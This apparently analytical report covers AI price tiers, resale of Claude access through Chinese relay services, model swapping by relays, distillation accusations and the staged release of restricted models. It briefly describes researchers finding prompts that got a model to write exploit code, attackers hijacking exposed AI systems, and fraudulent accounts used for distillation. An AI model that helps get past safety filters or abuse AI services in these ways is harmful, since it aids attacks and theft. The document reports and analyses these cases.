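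Poorer countries were less likely to get early access. Anthropic didn't publish the list of countries, but the *Financial Times* named 14 of them, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. India was the only poorer country among the 14, and none was in Africa or Latin America. The newspaper's source described the countries as friendly to the United States. Anthropic said it intended to expand access much further.

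The quality of the cheapest tiers also matters more for people in poorer countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) studied a major free chatbot and found that people in low- and middle-income countries used it relatively more for schooling and paid work, and less for leisure, than people in rich countries did. A weaker free model therefore affects their education and work as well as their leisure. They also used English more than expected, especially where models perform badly in the country's main language. A lower price alone would not be enough for those users, who also need the cheap model to work in the language they speak.

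## How does resale undercut tiers?

Resale does little to undercut tiers of capability, because buyers can already choose freely among them. A customer who buys OpenAI's small Luna model can't turn it into Astra and resell it, so a reseller who wants to supply Astra has to buy it at the price everyone else pays.

Resale threatens differences in price for the same product, and AI companies have several. A flat subscription can cost far less than the same use bought by the token. Students, startups and large firms often pay less than others. Anthropic and OpenAI also don't sell in some countries, including China. Similar differences have produced resale markets for software licences and cloud commitments.

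The menu of token budgets that Bergemann and colleagues derived also depends on preventing resale. In the square-root example, the smallest customer paid 4.50 for one unit of computing and the largest paid 24 for 16 units, or 1.50 each. If customers could trade, someone could buy the large budget and sell it one unit at a time for 2, making a profit of 8, and nobody would pay 4.50 for a single unit.

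### How wide a price gap can get

Suppose an AI company charges 100 a month in a rich country and 40 in a poorer one. A reseller buys subscriptions at 40 and spends another 15 on each to deliver it to a customer in the rich country and to replace accounts that the company closes. Customers trust the reseller less than the company, so they would pay 25 less for the same service. The reseller can charge up to 75 for a subscription that cost 55, for a profit of up to 20.

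In general, resale is profitable when the gap between the two prices is larger than the reseller's costs plus the discount buyers demand because they trust the reseller less than the company. Here the costs and discount total 40, and the gap is 60. The company can remove the profit by narrowing the gap to 40 or raising the reseller's costs.

Resale erodes a price gap that is too wide only gradually, because buyers differ in how much they distrust resellers. A bank that can't let strangers read its documents wouldn't use a reseller at any price, while a student might hardly care. Resellers attract buyers like the student first, and those buyers may never have paid 100 anyway.

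Closing resellers' accounts early raises their cost for each dollar of use. Suppose a $200 monthly plan allows use worth $2,000 at API prices, spread evenly over the month, and setting up an account costs a reseller $20. If the account lasts the whole month, each dollar of use costs the reseller 11 cents. If the company closes it after a week, the cost is 47 cents, and after three days it is $1.10, more than the API price. The company therefore doesn't have to catch every account to stop resellers from undercutting the API, as long as the average account lasts less than about three days.

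If a company doesn't stop resellers from sharing subscriptions, it can lose money on serving the shared accounts as well as losing sales. Suppose a $200 plan allows up to $2,000 of use at API prices, and each dollar of that use costs the company 30 cents to serve. The company makes $170 on an ordinary subscriber who uses $100 worth, but it loses $400 on an account that a reseller splits among enough people to use the full $2,000.

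Reselling a vetted tier such as Mythos is riskier for the reseller, because an approved security firm could lose its approval and its reputation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports only one misuse case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, which concerned copying. The report includes only misuse that Anthropic caught.

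### The relay trade in China

Anthropic says national security is the reason it doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) describes this as a US government ban, but Anthropic presents it as its own policy. Many Chinese programmers prefer Claude and buy it through relays anyway.

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the resale trade, drawing on informal conversations and public discussions. Account suppliers collect accounts and payment cards in bulk. Relays pool the accounts, forward customers' requests through them and return the answers. Retailers buy access wholesale and resell it on shopping sites. The users are professors, students, hobbyists, programmers and companies, and most pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers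 and Fraud*, an article for the security firm Vectoral, Lenhard (2026) also describes a layer of account pools between the suppliers and the relays, though he says many operators run both.

Few people run the whole resale chain. When an AI company closes one relay's accounts, the relay's suppliers and customers remain, and according to Qian a replacement can start within hours. This specialization limits the damage from a ban, since a relay can buy new accounts.

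Nobody knows exactly how many people work in the trade. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites one occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its about 30 tenants resell access. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), a second-hand account of the same reporting, puts the number of resellers nationwide in the tens of thousands.

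Both published counts of relay servers come from the security company Team Cymru. It confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later raised the total to more than 80,000, according to Markovic (2026) in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*.

Both figures count servers, and one reseller can run many. In one cluster that Team Cymru examined, about 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or about 13 per relay. The scan may also miss part of the market. Nearly all of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two related programs, but Lenhard found that almost every relay he looked at ran one of two other programs.

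### What a relay charges

Qian reports that the usual resale price is about 1 yuan for $1 of official usage. At roughly 7 yuan to the dollar, that is 14 cents, or 86% off. She gives a range of 70% to 90% off. Lenhard tracks 49 relays, and the ten cheapest had median discounts between 94.1% and 97.8%.

Lenhard's main example contains a mistake. He says a package offering $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan gave buyers about $0.13 of usage for each dollar spent, which would make the relay nearly eight times as expensive as Anthropic. The 0.13 is actually the price in yuan of one dollar's worth of usage. The package cost about $61, so each dollar bought about $55 of usage. That is a 98% discount, in line with the rest of his figures.

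The real saving can be much smaller than the advertised one. Relay software deducts credit at a multiplier that the operator sets, so $3,333 of credit may not buy $3,333 of use. Qian points out that relays that keep switching accounts also tend to lose the discount for cached text. The agent job from the earlier comparison, which rereads 10 million tokens, costs $10 on Fable 5.2 when bought from Anthropic. Without the cached rate, the rereading costs $80 instead of $2, and the whole job uses $88 of credit. At roughly 14 cents per dollar of credit, the customer pays the relay about $12.60, more than Anthropic charges.

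### Where the discount comes from

A reseller should be able to charge more than the official price in a market that the company refuses to serve. Relays charge much less, so most of their supply must cost them much less, and competition makes them pass the saving on to customers.

| Source of the discount | Who bears the cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions split among many users | The AI company | Documented, share of the trade unknown |
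| Free credit and special discounts, resold | The AI company | Reported by Anthropic |
| Stolen cards, keys and accounts | Cardholders, other customers and the AI company | Documented cases, share unknown |
| Weaker models sold as stronger ones | The relay's customer | Tests of three relays support it |
| Sale of customers' logs | The relay's customer, who loses privacy | Alleged by Anthropic |

Qian describes relays dividing a single $200 Claude plan among several people by giving each an hourly quota. Most of Team Cymru's first 10,867 relays used a program whose latest version can turn subscriptions into API access, which supports her account. If a plan allows ten times its price in use, as in the example above, sharing it could explain a price of 14 cents. It couldn't explain a discount of 98%, which would require a plan that allows 50 times its price in use.

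Some suppliers collect the $5 credit Anthropic gives new accounts, and others resell education and corporate discounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) named education accounts, security research programs and startup programs as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

Theft is harder to measure. Qian says that some accounts come from stolen or fraudulent credit cards but that their share is difficult to verify. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign in which attackers searched for exposed AI systems and sold access to them. The security company Pillar Security set up decoy systems that recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. The owner of an exposed system is billed for the usage, so the reseller's supply costs almost nothing.

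The least certain source is the sale of logs. Every question and answer passes through the relay's server, and records of programmers working with Claude are good training material for other models. Several Chinese developers have said that relays offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. In May, Qian found no proof that relays were systematically selling them.

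In September, Anthropic alleged that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought conversations with Claude from a data vendor, which had obtained them from users of a relay service. 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓*, a column for ZDNet Korea, treats this as the missing evidence that relay users' conversations are sold. But it is a single allegation by a company with a commercial interest, and it doesn't show how common the practice is. If the practice is common, relays can sell access at a loss and make up the difference by selling logs. A relay that pays 20 cents for a dollar of usage and sells it for 14 cents needs only 6 cents from the logs to break even.

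### What relay customers receive

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether relays deliver the models they advertise. They found 17 relay services that 187 academic papers had used, and audited three of them between September and December 2025, testing eight models at each. Later accounts, including Qian's, wrongly say that they audited all 17.

In the most widely repeated result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three relays. The team also ran a fingerprinting test, which compares a model's answers to set questions with those of known models, and the result matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three relays. The researchers suggest that the relays may have served the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. Qian and 안 both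 present the gap in scores as evidence that relays swap models, but the paper doesn't support that reading.

The fingerprints of other models are better evidence of swapping. Eleven of the 24 combinations of model and relay failed the test. In a check on known models, the method was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, so only about one of the 11 failures is likely to be a false alarm.

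Four of the 11 matched a stronger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, so not all were cheaper substitutes. Six matched a weaker one. One relay charged the full official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched a small open-weight model, GLM-4 9B. That case is uncertain, because GPT-5 scored only 2 to 8 percentage points lower on a hard mathematics test at the two relays with this match, and a model that small should have done much worse. The relays may have sent different requests to different models, or the fingerprint may have been wrong.

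Across the 24 combinations, the relay's price had no detectable relation to how much accuracy fell, although one could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

### Why distrust limits the trade

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compare the relay business to George Akerlof's 1970 "market for lemons", in which used-car sellers who know more than buyers can drive good cars off the market. Suppose a month of genuine Claude is worth $60 to a student and a month of a weak substitute is worth $10. An honest relay spends $40 to supply the real model, and a dishonest one spends $3 on the substitute. A student who thinks half the relays are honest will pay at most $35, so the honest relay loses money and closes. Once students realize only dishonest relays are left, they will pay at most $10.

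The market hasn't collapsed this way. Customers rank relays by price and uptime, sites that test for swapped models have appeared, and many buyers in China have no official service to go back to. But reputations are hard to build. The researchers couldn't verify who ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time they revised their paper. Offering an unregistered AI service is also illegal in China. According to Qian, small relays mostly go unpunished and larger ones run more risk, so a relay has little reason to grow into a trusted brand.

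Distrust of relays protects the seller's top prices because the customers who would pay the most for a strong model usually have the most to lose from a bad answer or a leaked document. A law firm that pays for Fable because it needs accurate work won't want a relay that might send its questions to GLM. In effect, relays sell a damaged version of Claude that appeals mainly to people who would pay less, although the AI company doesn't choose the damage or collect the money.

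Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend that AI companies offer a simple way to check whether a service is running the real model. This would help scientists who depend on relays, but it would also remove one obstacle to the relay trade, so companies have a commercial reason not to offer it.

### What enforcement costs honest customers

An AI company can make resale harder by checking who its customers are. Qian reports that since April 2026, Anthropic has required some Claude users to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie. Some honest users will fail the check or refuse it.

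Suppose 20,000 of a company's million accounts belong to resellers. If a check catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it closes 18,000 reseller accounts and 9,800 honest ones, so more than a third of the closed accounts belong to honest customers. A reseller can replace an account for a few dollars, but an honest customer may lose months of saved work.

Limits on use narrow the gap itself. If the company in the earlier example halved the allowance on its $200 plan, a reseller's lowest cost per dollar of use would double to 22 cents. An engineer who uses the plan heavily would also lose half the allowance, but ordinary subscribers, who use far less, wouldn't notice. A company can also tighten the conditions for its discounts, as Anthropic did in February for education, security research and startup accounts, but real students and founders then have to prove more to qualify.

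In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported countries such as China. Before that, a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore could buy Claude legally. The rule applies whatever the company uses Claude for, and some of the excluded companies presumably went to the relays, so restricting one route into China may have added customers to another.

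People who have never dealt with a relay also pay. Resellers look for unprotected AI applications that they can use for free computing, so a developer who puts a chatbot on a public website risks a large bill. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in July that he had already been cautious about making his AI applications public and that the relay market made him more so.

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) argues that Washington already has the tools to go after the resellers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) is more pessimistic.

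The structure of the relay trade supports those who doubt it can be shut down. The first 10,867 relays that Team Cymru found were spread across 457 hosting networks, and no single company hosted more than about 11% of them. American officials couldn't easily block payments either. Of the 100 relay services that Chainalysis surveyed, 40% accepted cryptocurrency, so a crackdown on crypto payments wouldn't affect the other 60%. WeChat and Alipay are Chinese, so Chinese authorities could do more than American ones to stop payments through them, but Qian says that Beijing isn't especially motivated to stop its developers from using American models.

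Penalties on the parts of the resale chain outside China, such as hosting companies in the United States, might still work by raising the reseller's costs. They can protect a price gap without ending the trade if they make resale cost more than it earns.

### From resale to copying

Relays also help rivals with distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. A company that can't buy those answers directly can get them through a relay. Distillation is a normal technique that AI companies use on their own models, but they dispute its use on a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

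In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a September report, Anthropic named seven companies and, according to 안, attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic also alleged that MiniMax ran a relay through a separate company. 안 discloses that he helps MiniMax sell in South Korea.

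Three US agencies made similar accusations on September 8. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* lists the six companies they named, five of which were also among the seven Anthropic named. China's commerce ministry replied that companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened to respond if Washington used distillation as a pretext to hold back Chinese firms.

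Traffic data alone can't show who is copying. Team Cymru saw 17 relays send Anthropic 58 times as much data as they received, which its researchers said could fit large-scale automated querying. But a coding agent that resends everything it has read at each step produces the same pattern. The agent job priced above reads 105 tokens for every one it writes. Team Cymru couldn't see the contents of the traffic and didn't claim to have confirmed distillation.

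A relay's low price probably matters much less to someone copying a model than to a student. Suppose each of Alibaba's alleged exchanges used 1,000 input and 2,000 output tokens at $5 and $25 per million, roughly what Anthropic charged for Opus in June. The 151 million exchanges would have cost about $8.3 million at the official price and $1.2 million at a relay's. Alibaba could afford either but couldn't get Anthropic's permission. Closing the gap between subscription and API prices would therefore take customers from the relays without removing the reason to copy.

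Copying might be easier to detect if fewer ordinary customers used relays, because it would then be a larger share of the relays' traffic. Anthropic described a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed copying with requests from unrelated customers.

Copying lowers the top price mainly if it lets a rival release its version in the first few months, before the original has lost most of its revenue share anyway. Outsiders can't tell how much time copying saves, because the companies accused of it also do their own research and don't publish what they trained on. Anthropic says these companies' progress depends in significant part on American models, but Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China and would like policymakers to believe that those limits work.

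## When do buyers win better access?

Sellers can lose control of a tier through resale and copying, but they are also tempted to open tiers up themselves, and sometimes do. Economists usually trace this temptation to Ronald Coase. In *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), he imagined one person who owned all the land in the United States. After selling part of it at a high price, the owner would gain by selling the rest at a lower price. Buyers who foresaw the second sale would refuse to pay the high price in the first.

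Suppose an AI company sells permanent licences to a model, which cost nothing to supply, and 100 customers value a licence at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100. At a price of 50, half of them buy and the company earns 2,500. It can then cut the price to 25 and earn another 625 from the remaining customers, and then cut again. A customer who values the licence at 60 gains 10 by buying today and 35 by waiting for the first cut. If customers don't much mind waiting, hardly anyone pays 50. Coase concluded that the price would fall almost at once to what competing sellers would charge.

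He also saw that renting removes most of the problem. If the company rents access to 50 customers at 50 a month, it earns 2,500 a month. Cutting the rent to 25 would bring in 25 more customers but halve what the first 50 pay, so revenue would fall to 1,875. The company therefore has no reason to cut the rent, and customers gain nothing by waiting.

Buyers nearly always rent access to AI models, by the token or by the month, except for open-weight models, which they can download and keep. Coase's argument therefore gives little reason to expect the top price of a closed model to fall, so pressure for concessions must come from another source.

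### Revenue from customers the seller turns away

A company that rents out a model resists lowering its price because its existing customers would pay less too, but it can admit more customers to a vetted tier without cutting the price. If 200 approved firms pay the ordinary price and 1,000 unapproved firms would pay the same, admitting 100 more adds their payments and doesn't reduce anyone else's. The company holds back mainly because of the risk of misuse, so it has a reason to admit more customers as soon as it believes it can control that risk. It also has a reason to move quickly, since a frontier model typically loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks.

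The table lists the main occasions in 2026 when Anthropic and OpenAI widened, withdrew or restored access to their best models.

| What customers lacked | Restricted from | Opened | Days | What they got | Who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Mythos-class model | April 7 | June 9 | 63 | Fable 5, with cybersecurity and biology held back | Mostly Anthropic's own plans |
| Fable 5, after the US order | June 12 | July 1 | 19 | The same model with a stricter filter | Anthropic, security experts |
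| Mythos 5, after the US order | June 12 | June 26 | 14 | Access for over 100 US organizations, never general | Anthropic, security experts |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 | 13 | The whole family, with sensitive security work held back | OpenAI |
| Secure place for Fable 5 in subscriptions | June 9 | July 20 | 41 | A place in the $100 and $200 plans only | Subscribers, OpenAI's rival model |
| Milder Fable cybersecurity filters | June 9 | September 1 | 84 | About 60% fewer interventions for some users | Developers |
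| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | September 4 onward | 1 or more | Astra in paid plans, with top security abilities held back | OpenAI's own schedule |

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Reports differ on how many organizations had Mythos Preview because they count different groups. The figure of about 40 leaves out the 11 outside launch partners that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named on April 7. The figure of 150 covers only the organizations that Anthropic added on June 2, which brought the total to about 200. Those organizations had to meet security requirements before they could start, so some may not have had the model when Fable 5 came out a week later.

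In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to release Preview generally, and it never did. It said its goal was to let customers use models of that class once it had better safeguards. On June 2, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. On June 9, it announced that its safeguards were now robust enough for a general release.

The company can't have built them in a week. It later said it had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch, so the June 2 post probably described work that was nearly finished. Anthropic also made the release possible by accepting a filter that blocked too much.

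Competition was a reason to hurry, though no rival had yet forced the decision. Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, but OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 just 24 days later, on June 26. Its top model, Sol, scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on browser software, against 74.2% for Mythos Preview. A company that waited for a perfect filter would have lost most of its lead before it sold anything.

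### The June order

On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched them off for everyone. A seller can give customers different access only on the basis of traits it can check.

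Renting made this possible, because a customer who rents loses the software when the seller cuts access. A customer with a permanent licence and a copy of the software would have kept working.

The directive did not affect Anthropic's other models, and some organizations still had Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco had kept it. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, whose work is as defensive as theirs but which isn't American, lost its access.

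The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a launch partner of Project Glasswing. The researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic answered that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. It argued that a standard this strict would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

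Others also objected to the order. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, reported on the security experts' appeal three days after the order. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a consultancy, described open letters from researchers and a bipartisan letter of June 18 in which members of the House of Representatives demanded the order's legal justification.

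The negotiations explain the timing better than any of these appeals. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work on the risks had "yielded significant progress" and allowed it to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gets Greenlight From US to Restore Mythos Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) counted more than 100 of them, about half of the organizations that had been in the program. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

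In exchange, 9to5Mac reported, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. It also promised officials computing power for their tests and expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. A new filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic admitted that it also flags more of users' harmless requests during routine coding.

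Mythos 5 came back more slowly outside the United States. When Fable returned worldwide, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its foreign partners and the rest of its American ones. The order removed a price tier briefly, but it affected the vetted tier for longer by adding nationality to the conditions for entry.

Government agencies were not guaranteed access either. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported on June 23 that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 in a separate dispute. The Pentagon affirmed its own ban on Mythos in September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

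### How an exception becomes routine

On the day the government readmitted the first Mythos customers, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It did so at the government's request and told officials who they were. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month on a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government early access for up to 30 days before a broader release. OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

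OpenAI complied with the restrictions but objected to them in the same post. The company said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and security defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The seller pressed for wider access on its customers' behalf, since every excluded customer was also a lost sale.

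General release followed 13 days later, within the 30 days that the executive order allowed. OpenAI had said from the start that it expected to release the model in the coming weeks, so its protest may have changed nothing. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced that customers would get all three models, but that only verified users would keep access to the most sensitive security abilities. Sol's filters also blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that the filters would interfere with some harmless work, and let users retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

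By September, OpenAI was again restricting a first release. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its own safety rules, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that it went first to organizations in the Daybreak program. According to Semafor, this was meant to let businesses fix vulnerabilities. In the autumn, Google similarly kept Gemini 4 Carbon in limited release for about 13 days. Anthropic had presented a head start for defenders as an unusual step in April, but by autumn it had become a normal part of launching a powerful model.

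Waiting customers had also become easier to placate. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI gave paying users one reset of their usage allowance for each day they had to wait for Astra. The wait was short, and the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote on September 4 that the rollout had reached the Plus plan. But Plus subscribers could use Astra only in Codex and in ChatGPT's mode for longer jobs. Using it in an ordinary chat required a plan costing at least $100 a month or a business plan, so access still varied by price within the general release.

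Exceptions also set precedents that help buyers. Once Anthropic had admitted about 200 organizations to Glasswing by invitation, it was hard to justify not letting similar organizations apply. On October 6, about six months after the first invitations, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the top level of its verification program, which other organizations can apply to join. Banks won a similar exception to the limits on exported encryption in the 1990s.

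### Fable 5 in the subscription plans

At launch, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its paid subscriptions but planned to remove it on June 23, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits to use it. Anthropic expected demand to be high and hard to predict, and it hoped to restore the model to subscriptions once it had enough computing power.

The government's order interrupted this plan, and when Fable returned on July 1, Anthropic set a new cutoff at the end of July 7. Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026) reported that the company moved the cutoff to July 12 only hours before it was due to take effect. Anthropic later moved it again, to July 19. It then announced that from July 20, Fable 5 would be a standard part of the Max plans, at $100 and $200 a month, and of premium seats on Team plans. These subscribers could spend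 up to half their weekly allowance on it.

The second and third changes came just after a rival's release. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale on July 9 and temporarily lifted one of the usage limits on its paid plans on July 12. Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winning users simply because nobody knew how long Fable would stay in Claude subscriptions. After the July 20 announcement, Willison (2026) said in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that Sol had made Anthropic's plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model.

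The first extension fits that explanation less well. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that OpenAI announced its new model's release date late on July 7, the same evening that Anthropic postponed the cutoff. Anthropic could have been reacting to OpenAI, to angry subscribers or to its own figures on computing power.

The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* also credited competition, saying Sol performed similarly at a third of the cost. Sol's list prices were $5 and $30, compared with Fable's $10 and $50, but the actual saving varied by task. By OpenAI's own estimates, Sol cost about two-thirds as much as Fable on one set of coding tests, half as much on a broad index of ability, and a quarter as much on a test of long professional tasks.

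The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic's usage limits fell by 33% on the day Fable became permanent. The limits had been 50% higher than normal during a promotion, so a subscriber whose allowance went from 150 to 100 still had the normal amount.

Anthropic gave Pro subscribers, who pay $20 a month, only a one-time credit of $100 and then charged them API prices for Fable 5. The agent job priced earlier cost $20 on Fable 5, so the credit would cover five such jobs, and each additional job would cost as much as a month's subscription. Pro subscribers had complained too, and OpenAI was already offering Sol on its own $20 plan. But Anthropic conceded only to its highest-paying customers, which gave Pro subscribers a new reason to upgrade. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* shows the same division in December, with Fable 5.2 included in the Max and Ultra plans and sold to Pro subscribers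 by the token.

### What complaints achieved

Three days after launch, Anthropic cited complaints that Fable's filters were too broad as evidence to the government that the filters were strong. It also admitted that its new rule requiring 30 days of data retention had "real costs for us with customers".

On September 1, 84 days after launch, Anthropic announced cybersecurity filters that intervened less often and a new option for businesses that wanted protection equivalent to having no data retained. Axios presented the release as a response to customers' concerns. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude.

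Perla's remark suggests why companies listen to complaints. Complaints do a seller little harm until customers have an alternative, and routing software makes switching easy. But Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false alarms as testing continued, so it would probably have loosened its restrictions somewhat even without complaints. The September release also came two days before Astra's. Companies tend to answer critics in the same week that a competitor launches something, so it is hard to separate the influence of complaints from that of a rival's launch.

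### Tiers that disappear and tiers that refill

The restricted group for GPT-5.6 disappeared after July 9, when verified customers could get everything its members had. The Mythos tier lasted, although much of what it once contained is now on general sale. In April, only its members had Anthropic's best model for coding, analysis and security work. The coding and analysis became available to everyone in June with Fable 5, and since September customers have also been able to use Fable to look for vulnerabilities. Mythos members still have mainly the freedom to write exploits and do advanced biology, but they can do more with it than in April because Anthropic has replaced the underlying model three times.

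OpenAI planned for its price tiers to work this way. When it launched GPT-5.6, it called Sol, Terra and Luna "durable capability tiers" that could each advance on its own schedule. A customer can keep buying Terra while OpenAI improves the model sold under that name, as it did on October 26 with the release of GPT-6.1 Terra. Prices can also change separately. On July 30, three weeks after launch, OpenAI cut Luna's prices by 80%, from $1 and $6 to $0.20 and $1.20.

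In July, OpenAI's flagship model was Sol, priced at $5 and $30 per million input and output tokens. In September, OpenAI added a higher tier with Astra, which cost $10 and $50, the same as Fable (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). By November, Sol's price had fallen to $2 and $10, so its buyers were getting a newer model for 33–40% of the July price. But a customer who always wanted OpenAI's best model paid twice as much per input token in September as in July, and was still paying more than the July price in December.

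At the same time, the gap between OpenAI's highest and lowest prices widened. The most expensive GPT-5.6 model cost five times as much as the cheapest, and GPT-6.2 Astra now costs 80 times as much as GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI has made repeated concessions in each tier, but its price range leaves more room for tiers than it did in July.

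## What does enterprise software licensing show?

Business software companies have sold in tiers for decades, while AI price tiers are only a few years old. The gap between price and cost is even wider for software, because a second copy of a program costs almost nothing to make. Varian's (1998) lecture slides, *Versioning Information*, use the example of Quicken, a personal finance program that sold for $20 in its ordinary edition and $60 in its Deluxe edition. If a boxed copy cost $3 to make and ship, the seller kept $17 on an ordinary copy and $57 on a Deluxe one.

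Software costs little to copy, so a seller gains from any sale above a few dollars, even one to a student at a tenth of the business price. This makes it profitable to charge different prices, but it also makes the price gaps hard to maintain, because the better edition costs no more to copy than the cheaper one. Only rules and technical locks keep the prices apart, and customers can try to get around them because they have the copy.

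### Ways to charge for the same program

Editions divide customers by the features they need. Server software, which many people in a company use at once, usually also has a charge that grows with use. Windows 2000 Server cost $999 with five client access licences, $1,199 with ten and $1,799 with 25, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *As Complex As It Gets Windows 2000 Licenses* (2000). These prices work out to about $800 for the server and $40 for each licence, which lets one computer use the server.

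In 2003, Microsoft began letting customers count people instead of computers when buying licences. *Prices Same or Lower for Windows Server 2003* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003) noted that this was cheaper for people who used several devices. *Some Windows 2000 Server Products Get Per-Processor Pricing* (Horwitz, 2000) explained that Microsoft also offered to charge for some products, such as its SQL Server 2000 database, by the number of processors in the server, with no client licences. That suits a public website, whose owner can't count the visitors in advance.

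Large and academic customers pay less for software. Microsoft's Enterprise Agreements, its contracts with big organizations, gave discounts of 6%, 9% or 12% depending on the number of seats, according to The ITAM Review's *Microsoft Pricing Changes* (2025). Autodesk, which makes the AutoCAD design program, sold separate commercial, educational and student licences. The commercial licence cost the most and had the fewest restrictions, and Autodesk barred customers from using educational copies for paid work.

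AutoCAD runs just as well in an architect's office as in a student's bedroom, so sellers have to enforce these rules. Many contracts let the seller audit a customer by comparing the number of copies in use with the number paid for. Autodesk also required an activation code, but a customer who had one could activate more computers without telling the company. *Vernor v. Autodesk, Inc.* (2010), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, describes an earlier case in which the Los Angeles County sheriff's department bought 3,663 licences for a program and installed it on 6,007 computers. The seller sued, and the court rejected the department's defense that only 3,663 people could use the program at once.

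### Windows NT Workstation and Server

In 1993, Microsoft launched its business operating system, Windows NT, at about $350 for the basic edition and $1,500 for the server edition. Neither edition limited the number of users. Ruley (1996) wrote in *Let the Buyer Beware* that Microsoft used these generous terms to win customers from Novell, a more expensive rival. In 1994, Microsoft renamed the basic edition Workstation and limited it to sharing files and printers with ten other computers at a time. It cut the price of Server to $700 but started charging about $30 for each computer that connected to it.

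The web made the ten-computer limit much more important. A company could run a website on Workstation by adding web server software from Netscape or the publisher O'Reilly & Associates, while Server came with Microsoft's own web server. Microsoft planned to make Workstation 4.0 refuse more than ten internet connections at once. After protests, it dropped the block in July 1996 but kept the limit in the licence, according to *The Ten-Connection Limit in NT Workstation* (O'Reilly, 1997). Netscape estimated that 70% of its customers on NT used Workstation, so many of them were in breach of the licence.

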